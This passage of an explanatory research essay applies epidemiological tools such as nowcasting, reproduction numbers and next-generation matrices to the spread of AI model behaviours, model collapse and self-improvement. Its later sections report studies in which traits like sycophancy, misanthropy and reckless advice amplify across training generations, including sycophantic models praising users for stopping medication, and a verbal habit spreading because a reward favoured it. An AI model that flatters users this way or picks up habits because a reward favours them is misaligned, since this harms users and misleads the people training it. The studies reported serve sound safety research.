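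A more recent project estimated shares instead of counts, which is closer to measuring the prevalence of a behaviour. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated weekly estimates of the share of COVID-19 infections caused by each variant, from October 2024 to June 2025. Laboratories have to sequence a sample to identify its variant, so there was rarely any data for the most recent week or two, and the data took about 90 days to become nearly complete.

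Late reporting lowers recent counts, but it doesn't bias a variant's share if sequences of every variant arrive equally late, because the delay removes the same fraction of that variant's sequences and of the total. The early shares therefore need no scaling up, though they are hard to estimate reliably from so few samples. A baseline model that pooled sequences from across the country performed well, and most of the five more specialised models were about as good or slightly worse. Models built for a single location did better than those covering every state. MacArthur and colleagues suggest that the teams behind the single-location models may have had more local data and received it sooner.

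The project's organisers also had to deal with changing definitions. In April 2025, scientists split one variant group in two, so some viruses changed category after teams had submitted their estimates. To score the estimates fairly, the organisers classified late-arriving sequences by the definitions in force when the teams made their estimates. OpenAI's list of creature words also grew during its investigation. A developer who extends such a list has to recount the old responses with the new list, or the behaviour will seem to jump on the day the list changed.

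### Which AI data arrive late?

Developers can measure many behaviours without a reporting delay. If a company samples 1,000 responses from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and a program searches them for creature words, the count is complete within minutes. Nowcasting adds nothing, because no more cases from that sample will be reported later. The same is true of a search through yesterday's stored conversations. Either count can still be wrong, for example because the program makes detection errors, but correcting for delay wouldn't fix that.

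One possible exception is a count taken partway through a reinforcement learning batch, which leaves out long rollouts that haven't finished. If the behaviour tends to make rollouts longer, its prevalence will look too low. The developer can avoid this by waiting for the whole batch to finish.

Human review takes longer. If reviewers work through a random sample in random order, the responses they have labelled so far give an unbiased estimate of prevalence, as with the virus variants. But if they get a second opinion on doubtful cases, the responses that show the behaviour may be the last to get a label. The most recent prevalence estimates would then be too low, and a reporting triangle of the completed labels could help correct them.

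User complaints can arrive very late. Ace Linguist's post came more than a year after the first "gremlin" in the blogger's chats. Many complaints also can't go into a triangle. The post by pants2 about GPT-5.4's goblins, for example, didn't date each conversation. A complaint form that attaches the conversation, with its date and model version, would solve that problem.

A new model has no complaint history to use for estimating how long users take to complain. The software by Johnson and colleagues can borrow delays from another dataset, so a developer could start with those of the previous model. This assumes that users complain about both models equally fast. That assumption is least certain just after a launch, when many people are trying the new model and talking about it.

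Public text is even harder to work with. A developer measuring how much of the web shows a model's verbal habit has to wait for someone to collect the pages, and a page may not show when its text was written, which is needed to assign it to a row of the triangle. Academic abstracts are more suitable because they have publication dates, though these come some time after the writing.

When reports arrive late, the simplest response is to ignore the most recent weeks. According to Johnson and colleagues, most health agencies with this problem either do that or publish the uncorrected figures. If complaints take three weeks to come in, waiting for complete counts delays a warning by up to three weeks, and a nowcast can recover some of that time. Sampling the model directly would usually avoid the delay entirely. Nowcasting is therefore most useful for behaviours that a developer doesn't yet know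 to look for or can't reproduce with its own prompts, and for outsiders who have no access to the developer's logs.

### AI incidents and self-driving cars

Outsiders often rely on public databases of AI incidents, which fill up slowly because someone has to discover an incident and report it, and an editor has to approve the report. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nowcasting to one of these, the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news coverage. They scaled up recent counts to allow for late reports, then tried to adjust for *exposure* (the amount of use during which incidents could happen) and for media attention. Finally, they assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "Rare Occurrence" or "Rapid Expansion".

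To check the results, Abraham and colleagues compared the 75 self-driving incidents in the database with collision and mileage records from California. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and to report the miles driven each year. The incidents in the database had taken an average of 170 days to appear there.

The two sources barely agreed. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Their phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that was achieved, was (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

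Much of the disagreement over phases was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and Abraham and colleagues assigned all of these months to the phase "No Evidenced Occurrence". California recorded at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed about 13 times, which is a better rate but still poor. The stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, contains 74 months, not 85, so there is also an error somewhere in the dates.

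Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues shifted the two series against each other by up to six months in either direction, and no shift gave a statistically significant correlation. The best match, with the database two months behind, had a correlation of 0.199. Most collisions never entered the database. California recorded up to 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month.

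News coverage can even move in the opposite direction from the events. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the database rose because of the press coverage. Correcting for delay would only have made the estimate of that extra coverage more accurate.

The mandatory records also supplied an *exposure denominator*, a measure of use to divide the incident count by. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per mile drifted down. Abraham and colleagues read this as a sign that the incidents were due to growing use rather than growing danger. The data are too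 weak to establish that, because the decline could easily be chance (p = 0.274) and some of the incidents happened outside California.

If a chatbot's traffic doubles and its behaviour stays the same, complaints should roughly double too, so a count of complaints has to be compared with the number of conversations. Prevalence doesn't have this problem because it is already divided by the number of responses. The complaint count has to be corrected for reporting delay before the rate is calculated. The developer knows today how many conversations took place yesterday, but yesterday's complaints are still arriving, so an uncorrected complaint rate will always seem to be improving.

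Abraham and colleagues conclude that their statistical method can't determine the phase of a risk by itself. They recommend leaving that judgement to experts who know how companies are using a technology, with the statistics as one input.

### Did the adjusted deepfake data give an earlier warning?

The same study's result for deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people, seems more encouraging. The database contained 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, and monthly counts stayed near zero until they surged in 2023. After Abraham and colleagues adjusted the counts for exposure and media attention, they found a lasting upward shift in March 2022, well before the surge.

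Nowcasting had little to do with that, because the correction for late reports applied only to the last four months of data, more than three years after the shift. It could multiply the most recent month's count by as much as five, a limit chosen to prevent implausible corrections rather than measured from the data. Half of the incidents since 2021 had entered the database within a day. If those delays were typical, about half of a month's incidents should be in the database when the month ends, and a factor of about two would be enough. The true delays may be longer, because the data don't include reports that haven't arrived yet. Either way, a fivefold correction would be a fragile basis for an alarm, since one extra report would add five incidents to the estimate.

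The shift in March 2022 came from the other adjustments. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars users gave eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with less weight on older stars. They then fitted a curve to the whole series, using this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend, and looked for months with more incidents than the curve predicted. An analyst in March 2022 couldn't have done this, because the curve depends on data from the following three and a half years.

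The date also depends on the settings. The main shift falls in February 2022 with other ways of discounting old stars, and in September 2021 in one check. When Abraham and colleagues let the method divide the series into more periods, the main rise came in January 2023, about when the raw counts surged. The apparent lead therefore ranges from more than a year to almost nothing. It is also based on very few incidents, since the database recorded only about 0.7 a month from October 2021 to December 2022, or roughly ten in total.

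Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the release of easy face-swapping tools, including one called Roop. But their appendix connects Roop with the "2023 viral explosion", which fits the later date better. The finding that deepfake incidents became much more common after 2022 is solid. It holds under nearly all the settings they tried and is visible in the raw counts.

The exposure index could also hide real growth. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate so far, but the adjusted series was close to its long-run average because the index had risen too. Each use of the tools may have become less likely to cause an incident, or stars may be a poor measure of use. If a developer divided complaints by a denominator that grew faster than real use, a growing habit could likewise look stable.

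A fair test of early warning would repeat the whole analysis for each month of 2021 and 2022, using only the incidents, stars and search data available at the time, and record the first month that triggered a warning.

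## What would a reproduction number mean in a training pipeline?

EpiEstim would return a value of R for weekly mentions of "goblin" just as it does for influenza cases. That value would be meaningful only if one mention helps to cause later ones and the analyst has defined what counts as a case, what a case can infect and how long that takes. Biology determines most of this for an infection, but the analyst has to choose the definitions for a model's behaviour, and some of those choices change the size of R.

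### Translating the terms

| Term | In an epidemic | In training | What the analyst has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | One recorded infection | One response that a detector flags | Whether a response with three goblins is one case or three |
| Host | A person who can catch the infection | One of a fixed number of responses to stated prompts | Whether the host is a response, a training example, a model or a whole corpus |
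| Transmission | One person infects another | Training on a case makes the next model more likely to produce others | Whether to include indirect routes, such as a biased reward model |
| Generation interval | Time between an infection and those it causes | One model generation | Whether to use a single update within a reinforcement learning run instead |
| Recovery | A person stops being infectious | A case leaves the training data | Whether old text that stays in the corpus still counts as infectious |
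| Importation | Infections from outside the chain | Cases due to human text, prompts or a standing reward | Whether text from other companies' models is inside or outside the chain |

The number of hosts has to stay fixed, so the analyst should count cases per 1,000 or per million responses. Raw counts rise with traffic, and a tenfold rise in traffic alone would give an R of 10.

Health workers can sometimes establish who infected whom, but a case in training also can't be traced to the earlier case that caused it, because training blends all the examples into one set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. R therefore has to measure how much extra cases today would add to the next generation. If raising today's prevalence from 1.0% to 1.1% would raise the next generation's from 1.80% to 1.95%, R is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. The growth factor is higher, at 1.80/1.0 = 1.8, because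 it includes cases that would have appeared anyway.

Measuring R in this sense requires an experiment, such as training one successor on the usual data and another on the same data with the cases removed. The experiment would also show how to classify a standing reward. If the developer starts every model from human text and applies the same reward, the behaviour returns regardless of what the previous model did, so all its cases are imports. If the developer uses the reward to select which of the old model's responses enter the new training data, the reward is part of transmission.

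R depends on the length of a generation, which is partly a convention. If the odds of a rare behaviour rise by 1% with each update in a reinforcement learning run, R is 1.01 when a generation is one update and about 2.7 when it is a hundred updates. Both values are above 1 and describe the same growth, although only the second looks alarming.

### Reuse without selection

Suppose a company trains each model entirely on unfiltered text generated by the previous model. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) works out what then happens to a word, using n-gram models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in the training text.

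In the simplest version, the model ignores the preceding words and draws every word at its current frequency. If a word fills k of the M positions in the corpus, each of the M positions in the new corpus has a k/M chance of containing it. The expected new count is M × k/M = k. Each occurrence leaves one successor on average, so unfiltered reuse has an R of exactly 1.

The actual count still varies by chance. Geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, for gene variants that neither help nor harm their carriers, and they call this variation *drift*. In one generation, a rare word's count typically changes by about its square root. That is 1% for a word used 10,000 times but 50% for a word used 4 times, which has about a 5% chance of at least doubling. A developer who tracks a thousand words used 4 times each should therefore expect about fifty to at least double without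 any selection.

Most rare words eventually disappear. A word used once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, and in Riis's model it cannot return. A word that fills k of M positions eventually takes over the whole corpus with probability k/M, and otherwise dies out. For a word used 5 times in 100,000, that probability is 1 in 20,000. Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using models that predict each word from the previous two. After 12 full replacements, between 41% and 47% of the original vocabulary survived. Unusual spellings that he had added to Austen's text also declined, so drift removes quirks as well as good prose.

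The same theory covers partial replacement, where the estimate of R depends on how the analyst defines recovery. If a company replaces a quarter of the corpus in each generation, an occurrence of a word produces an average of 0.25 new copies per generation and stays in the corpus for an average of four generations, so R is 0.25 × 4 = 1. An analyst who assumed that text stops being infectious after one generation would report an R of 0.25, even though the word's frequency is steady.

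Something above the threshold can also die out by chance. Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, explains how to calculate the probability of this. If each case causes a Poisson-distributed number of new cases with a mean of 1.5, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out about 42% of the time. An outbreak that starts from ten independent cases dies out about once in 6,000 times. A behaviour seen in a single training example may therefore disappear even if it is above the threshold.

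Riis does not claim that transformers, the networks behind current language models, behave like n-gram models. Transformers give almost every word some probability, so a lost word can return. But the neutral result doesn't depend entirely on n-grams, because Riis also proves that a learner trained to predict the next word recovers the word probabilities in its training text if it can represent them. If it then generates text by sampling from those probabilities, it passes them on unchanged. Always picking the most likely word instead makes reuse non-neutral even when no judge prefers one word over another, because a word with a 60% share in some context goes to 100% and the alternative with 40% disappears.

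### A simple model with selection

Companies usually filter model text before they train on it. Riis points out that a filter can favour a word indirectly when the word tends to lead to text that passes. This resembles the goblins, which seem to have satisfied a reward for playfulness. As an illustration, the following model adds such a filter to an invented pipeline. Nobody has fitted it to a company's data.

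Let p be the current prevalence, and let a be the share of the next model's training data that the current model generated. The rest is fresh human text.

1. The current model produces the behaviour in a share p of its outputs.
2. The filter is w times as likely to keep an output with the behaviour as one without it. The share of kept outputs with the behaviour is wp/(1 − p + wp). While the behaviour is rare, this is close to wp.
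3. The next model reproduces what it trained on with fidelity c. If c is 1, training on outputs of which 2% show the behaviour gives a model that shows it 2% of the time.
4. The human text and the model outputs each contribute in proportion to their share of the data.

For a rare behaviour, this gives:

next p = (1 − a) × human-text level + a × c × w × p

The human-text level is the prevalence a model would have if it trained on human text alone. The part of the equation containing this level represents importation. The other part depends on the current prevalence, so R = a × c × w. With only model text, perfect fidelity and no selection, all three factors are 1, so R is 1, as in Riis's neutral case.

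If model outputs make up 30% of the data and fidelity is perfect, R exceeds 1 only when w exceeds about 3.3 (1/0.3). With no selection (w = 1), R is 0.3, because fresh human text dilutes the behaviour in each round of training. This differs from Riis's partial replacement, in which the retained text comes from the current corpus and already contains the behaviour. A behaviour with an R below 1 can still become more common for a while, rising towards a level that imports maintain.

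A selection ratio (w) of 3.3 is hard to reach if a company generates only a few answers to each prompt and keeps the best one. With three answers, w could be no higher than 3, even if the judge always preferred a rare behaviour. With four, w could reach 4, but the judge would have to pick the answer with the behaviour over the other three at least 83% of the time to reach 3.3. With 16, the judge would have to pick it only about 21% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

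R can't be calculated from the goblin audit. The audit counted the datasets in which the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs with creature words, but w depends on how much more often the pipeline kept those outputs. OpenAI published neither that ratio nor the share of model-written text in the training data.

### Why log-odds are the better scale

The equation for a rare behaviour would eventually predict a prevalence above 100%, but the full expression in step 2 prevents this. In the simplest case, where all the training data come from the previous model and fidelity is perfect, the odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of w in each generation. The invented example below starts at a prevalence of 1% with a w of 2.

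| Model generation | Prevalence | Growth factor since the previous generation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | −4.60 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.98 | −3.90 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 1.93 | −2.52 |
| 5 | 24.4% | 1.76 | −1.13 |
| 7 | 56.4% | 1.44 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 83.8% | 1.16 | 1.64 |

Prevalence follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. Selection stays equally strong throughout, and the log-odds rise by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, in every generation. But the growth factor of prevalence keeps falling, so someone watching it might conclude in generation 7 that the habit was fading, just after it had passed half of all responses. While the behaviour is rare, the log-odds and the logarithm of prevalence rise almost equally, so an early warning system loses nothing by switching to log-odds.

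Fresh human text lowers the ceiling on prevalence. With 30% model text, perfect fidelity and a w of 5, R is 1.5 at the start. If 0.1% of the human text contains the behaviour, prevalence levels off at about 12.7%. Even unlimited selection couldn't push it much above 30%, because the other 70% of the data hardly contains the behaviour. An R above 1 therefore doesn't mean a behaviour will dominate. The log-odds also stop rising in a straight line as prevalence nears the ceiling.

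### Two linked modes

The goblins had at least two kinds of host: responses with the Nerdy instructions and responses without them. Epidemiologists handle this with a *next-generation matrix*, which Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, set out for general use. Each entry is the expected number of new cases of one type that a single case of another type causes. An invented matrix for a personality mode and a default mode might look like this:

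| | Caused by one personality case | Caused by one default case |
|---|---|---|
| New personality cases | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New default cases | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The two modes can sustain the behaviour together, though neither can by itself, since 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. The overall R is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which cases grow per generation once the mix of types has settled. For a two-by-two matrix, it equals (T + √(T² − 4D)) / 2. T is the sum of the diagonal entries, here 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. D is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, here 0.56 − 0.10 = 0.46. This gives an R of 1.07.

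The total count can be misleading before the mix of modes settles. Starting from 100 personality cases, the total rises to 130, 149 and 164, and the first growth factor, 1.3, is well above the true R. Starting from 100 default cases, the total goes to 90, 89 and 92. A monitor that tracked only the total would record two generations of decline, although the behaviour was above the threshold throughout. Counting each mode separately would reveal the new personality cases.

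Once the mix of cases between the two modes has settled, cases in both grow by the same factor. OpenAI saw nearly equal proportional growth with and without the Nerdy instructions, though it was comparing samples taken during training, not successive model generations. This fits a linked system but doesn't determine the matrix entries. Both modes use the same weights, so one change to them could make the habit more common in both without any response in one mode causing a response in the other.

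The matrix also helps show whether acting on one mode is enough. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (van den Driessche, 2017) describes a *type reproduction number* for control measures that reach only one kind of host, such as spraying mosquitoes to stop malaria. It is the number of new cases of the targeted type that one such case eventually causes, both directly and through the other type. For the personality mode above, it is 0.8 + (0.5 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.13. Preventing at least 1 − 1/1.13, or 12%, of new personality cases would bring the whole system below the threshold.

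The calculation works only if the untargeted type can't sustain itself. If the default entry were 1.1 instead of 0.7, the habit would keep growing even after the personality was removed. Whether the habit could sustain itself after OpenAI retired Nerdy is an open question. GPT-5.5's higher rate of creature words doesn't show that it could, because that model's fine-tuning data already contained many examples of them.

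Case counts alone rarely identify every entry in the matrix. *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions* divided transmission between a high-risk and a low-risk group. Reconstructing the matrix required an assumption about how much of the contact involved the high-risk group, and the main analysis used 1%. Unlike a health agency, a developer can train a small test model on responses from only one mode and count the cases that appear in each mode.

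### Wang's infected corpora and models

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, applies a next-generation matrix to the whole AI ecosystem. Model collapse is the loss of quality and diversity that can occur when models train repeatedly on model-written text. The hosts are corpora and models. A corpus is infected if its share of synthetic text is high enough to measurably harm models trained on it, and a model is infected if it trained on too much synthetic text. Infection spreads in both directions between models and corpora. Filtering and retraining count as recovery.

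In the baseline scenario, a contaminated model stays in use for about 11 months and contaminates 0.216 corpora a month, or 2.4 in total. A contaminated corpus lasts about 8.4 months and contaminates 0.340 models a month, or 2.9 in total. (These totals treat the two populations as equally large, but their relative size cancels out when the totals are multiplied.) One contaminated model therefore leads to 2.4 × 2.9, or about 6.9, other contaminated models by way of the corpora. Wang reports the square root of this product, 2.62, as R₀, the *basic* reproduction number, which describes spread when almost every host is still uninfected. R₀ is 1.10 in the optimistic scenario and 6.63 in the pessimistic one.

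The square root appears because Wang counts each half of the loop as a generation. Dengue researchers face the same choice, since the virus passes from people to mosquitoes and back. *Day-to-Day Population Movement and the Management of Dengue Epidemics* notes that researchers usually report the squared value, which covers the full cycle. By that convention, the three scenarios give about 1.2, 6.9 and 44. Squaring changes the values considerably but leaves the threshold the same.

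The convention also affects the advice. In the baseline scenario, cutting both contamination rates by 62% would bring R₀ to 1, but a policy that affected only corpora or only models would have to cut that one rate by 85%. The square root makes the necessary change in any single rate larger, not smaller as Wang argues.

None of the three values is a measurement, as Wang states plainly. The corpus contamination rate comes from six estimates of the share of web text that AI generated, rising from 5% in January 2023 to 74% in April 2025, and the last of these is itself an extrapolation. The calibration has three further problems:

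- It attributes all of the growth in AI text to contamination. Much of the growth could simply reflect more people using chatbots, which would be importation. If so, the data say little about R₀.
- It uses a growth formula for a single population. The six estimates grow at about 0.098 a month, but the two-population model with the baseline values would grow at about 0.167. Changing the corpus rate to match the data, and leaving the rest alone, lowers R₀ from 2.62 to about 1.95.
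- The six estimates give the share of text that is synthetic, whereas the model needs the share of corpora above a threshold.

Wang also drew thousands of parameter combinations from wide ranges and found an R₀ above 1 in 98.2% of them. That percentage depends on the ranges chosen, so it isn't the probability that R₀ is above 1 in the real ecosystem.

The accompanying experiments are more informative. Wang trained chains of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each on text sampled from its predecessor. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 33.5 to 126.9 over seven generances when all the training text was synthetic. When half of it was fresh human text, perplexity reached only 35.9. This supports the role of the share a in the simple model above. The experiments support an epidemic less strongly, because the rise in the fully synthetic chain slowed.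 Perplexity rose 33 points between generations 1 and 3, then 25, then 20.

Even a well-measured R₀ for synthetic text wouldn't measure how a particular habit spreads. Synthetic text could spread through most corpora while a filter removed every mention of goblins from it.

### How a long cycle hides growth

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number, R, for AI capability. Better AI makes researchers more productive, and they then build better AI. Three quantities determine whether a small improvement leads to a larger one. The *gain* is how much an improvement could raise research productivity, the *closure* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and the *hardening* is how much more difficult the next improvement becomes. R is closure × gain / hardening. If an improvement could raise productivity by 30%, half of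 that gain survives, and further progress becomes 10% harder, R is 0.5 × 30/10 = 1.5.

More researchers or computing power can speed up progress in this model without changing R, so progress can be fast even when R is below 1. A system with R above 1 may still grow too slowly for anyone to notice, because each improvement can contribute to the next only once a successor model exists. However fast the research, the growth rate r can't exceed ln(R)/T, where T is the length of the development cycle. This limit comes from solving R = e^(rT), the formula for a fixed generation interval, for r.

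With an R of 1.5, the effect of an improvement takes at least 10 months to double if the cycle is six months, and at least 3.4 years if it is two years. Growth can be far slower than this limit when R is close to 1. With an R of 1.1 and the starting values of Burtsev's reference scenario, the effect would initially grow by less than 1% a year. Those values are illustrative, and Burtsev notes that nobody has yet estimated the gain or the hardening directly. The limit follows from the delay and doesn't depend on those values.

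The same delay applies to a verbal habit that spreads only between model generations. With an R of 1.5, the habit takes almost six generations to rise from 0.1% to 1% of responses. That is nearly six years if the company trains a successor annually, and less than two if it does so every four months. Prevalence doesn't change between releases, so daily counts from one model make the estimate of prevalence more precise but can't be used to measure growth.

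Burtsev also links several laboratories in a matrix and finds that, as with the two modes, they can exceed the threshold together even when each is below it alone. Verbal habits could spread between companies in a similar way if one company trains on text from another's models.

Because growth appears so late, Burtsev recommends measuring the parts of the loop instead of waiting for the growth to show. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attempt this for AI research. They multiply the strengths of the links around each feedback loop, then add the results. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. They roughly calculate that, to reach this threshold, a one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about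 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be growing.

A developer could treat a behaviour in the same way, before the next model exists. Records of the training data give the value of a. Comparing how often the pipeline keeps responses with and without the behaviour gives w. OpenAI's comparison of reward scores was a step towards that. Fidelity is harder to estimate because it takes a training run, though a small test model might give a rough value. The estimates would have to be fairly precise. With 30% model text and perfect fidelity, knowing only that w lies between 3 and 5 would put R anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5.

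## Do behaviours grow when models are trained on their predecessors' outputs?

In the simple model above, R equals the fidelity c when each model trains only on its predecessor's unfiltered text. Researchers have run this loop on small models, so their results indicate whether models copy a behaviour faithfully, lose some of it or exaggerate it. Most behaviours held steady or faded. Behaviours grew reliably only when something in the loop favoured them in every generation.

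An early result had suggested that growth was the normal outcome. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political text it had written, and the model leaned further to the right over successive cycles. The lean kept growing even when they prevented model collapse. In the first version of the study, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had reported that two of their three remedies worked against both the growing bias and model collapse, so the advice on prevention changed between versions. The study covered only one old model and one kind of bias.

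### Seven implanted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested a wider range. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a taste for reckless advice, superstitious optimism, mystical bliss or gloom about Nvidia's shares. Then they repeated three steps:

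1. The current model answers open-ended questions about everyday dilemmas.
2. Roe and colleagues train a fresh copy of the original model on those answers.
3. That copy becomes the current model.

Only text passes from one generation to the next. In a second version, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate model text that ends up in pretraining data.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how strongly each generation's answers to 12 test questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

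By that definition, 12 of the 270 document runs (4.4%) showed amplification. In the clearest cases, each model trained on only 30 documents. When each model trained on 50 documents, the same traits held steady or declined.

The question-and-answer runs were just as fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples and each later model trained on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples instead of 24, the score fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Results were steadier with larger samples. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, mystical bliss stayed roughly constant (a growth factor of about 1), and in some runs it lasted at least 20 generations.

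Chance probably explains part of this, because neutral drift is strongest in small samples, but it doesn't explain all of it. Roe and colleagues reran the growing cases with the same first model and new random numbers, and the behaviour grew again in 43 of 170 reruns. Superstitious optimism grew in none of its 20 reruns, while hopelessness grew in 20 of 30, so some of the first models in the hopelessness cases seem to have been prone to it.

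When the first model was retrained as well, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 reruns. This is weaker evidence against growth than the count suggests, because many of those runs had nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the first model's score from just above 5 to above 40. With different random numbers, the retrained model often failed to pick up the trait.

None of these runs gives a value of R. A score of 50 could mean that half the answers show the trait fully or that all of them show it mildly, so the ratio of two scores doesn't measure how much the trait's prevalence grew.

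### When training compares the new model with the old

Roe and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Each generation started training from the previous generation's weights. This simulates a company whose users always prefer the newest model.

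Under these conditions, superstitious optimism and mystical bliss grew across a wide range of settings, nearly reaching the maximum score in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately, and reckless advice barely increased.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this loop can reinforce itself. Suppose 20% of the latest model's responses show a trait, compared with 5% of the original's. In 19% of random pairs (0.20 × 0.95), only the preferred response shows it, and in 4% (0.80 × 0.05), only the rejected one does. Training therefore favours the trait by nearly 5 to 1. Once the trait appears in 50% of the latest model's responses, the ratio is 19 to 1. The selection ratio rises as the behaviour becomes more common, whereas it was constant in the simple model above.

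DPO penalises a model for straying from a reference model. Roe and colleagues reset the reference to the latest model at the start of each generation, so the penalty limited how much the model changed within each generation but not how much it changed in total.

The growth mostly vanished when each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model. The main exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, where the scores stopped rising after the second generation. Each copy gets only one round of training, which limits how far it can move from the original.

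Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training, and that developers could defend against it by limiting how many rounds build on one another. Their other tests suggest a narrower conclusion, that carrying the weights forward lets changes accumulate but produces growth only if something keeps pushing them in the same direction. When they trained a single model on its own documents without ever restarting it, they found no significant growth. Hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 reruns when fine-tuning continued from the previous weights, about as often as with restarts.

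### Does a growing trait ruin the model?

In the runs without preference training, models usually became less coherent as the behaviour grew. One superstitiously optimistic model reached roughly the maximum score by answering mostly in strings of lucky emojis, and a hopeless one got stuck repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues see this incoherence as a natural safeguard, since nobody would release such a model.

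This protection is incomplete, because some of the sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication. The preference-trained models mostly kept high coherence scores, although their sentences became much shorter. Filtering could weaken the protection further, because a company that discards incoherent outputs would keep the fluent ones that carry the trait.

Social bias can also rise before a model visibly deteriorates. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on professional biographies. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written itself from the opening words of real ones. Their main measure was the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations. After one round, the gap had risen from 13.2 to 15.8, while the model's score on a general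 knowledge test had barely moved, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round, the gap was 19.4 and the test score was 32.1%.

The gap grew by an average factor of 1.08 per round, but most of the increase came in the first and fourth rounds. Training on human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first synthetic round did. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5, while the knowledge score dropped to 24.6%, about the same as guessing. Another measure, the share of stereotyped sentences the model preferred, showed no clear trend in either version. Whether bias grew therefore depends on the measure and the number of rounds.

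Perplexity gave no warning in either version. Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on each round's training text, and it improved throughout because the model got better at predicting its own writing.

### Slow growth in ordinary words

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, counted features of the text directly, so the results can be expressed as growth factors. Liu sampled 3,000 texts from GPT-2, trained the same model further on them without filtering, and repeated this until there were eleven generations, including the original. Each generation started from the previous one's weights.

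Discourse markers, a list of 20 connecting words such as "however" and "moreover", became 126% more frequent over ten training steps. The average growth factor per step was therefore 2.26^(1/10), or 1.085. Of the 17 features Liu tracked, six rose and eleven fell. The table gives growth factors for some of them, calculated from their total changes.

| Feature | Change over ten steps | Average growth factor per step |
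|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers | +126% | 1.085 |
| Regular past tense | +80% | 1.060 |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% | 1.037 |
| Em-dashes | +29% | 1.025 |
| Relative clauses | −28% | 0.967 |
| Passive voice | −56% | 0.922 |
| Question marks | −92% | 0.780 |
| Exclamation marks | −99% | 0.609 |

Drift can't explain the rise in discourse markers. GPT-2 used about 1.6 of them per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so each generation's 768,000 tokens would have contained at least 1,200. Random drift would typically raise or lower a count of that size by about 3% per step.

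As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 the same way on fresh human text instead of its own output. Liu describes the changes as near zero, but the fastest-growing feature rose by about 4.7% per step, which would compound to 58% over ten steps. That is more than hedges or em-dashes rose under self-training. The growth in discourse markers under self-training clearly exceeds anything in the control, but some of the smaller rises may have other causes.

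Results from one model were also a poor guide to another. In Pythia-1.4B, discourse markers rose by 109%, much as in GPT-2, but question marks became 44% more common, whereas in GPT-2 they almost disappeared. Liu proposes that features fade faster the more nested grammar they require. This pattern was clear across five models, with a correlation of 0.54, but the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.18 in three shorter runs of GPT-2. Liu therefore cautions against using the pattern for early warning on a single short run.

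### A trend created by random numbers

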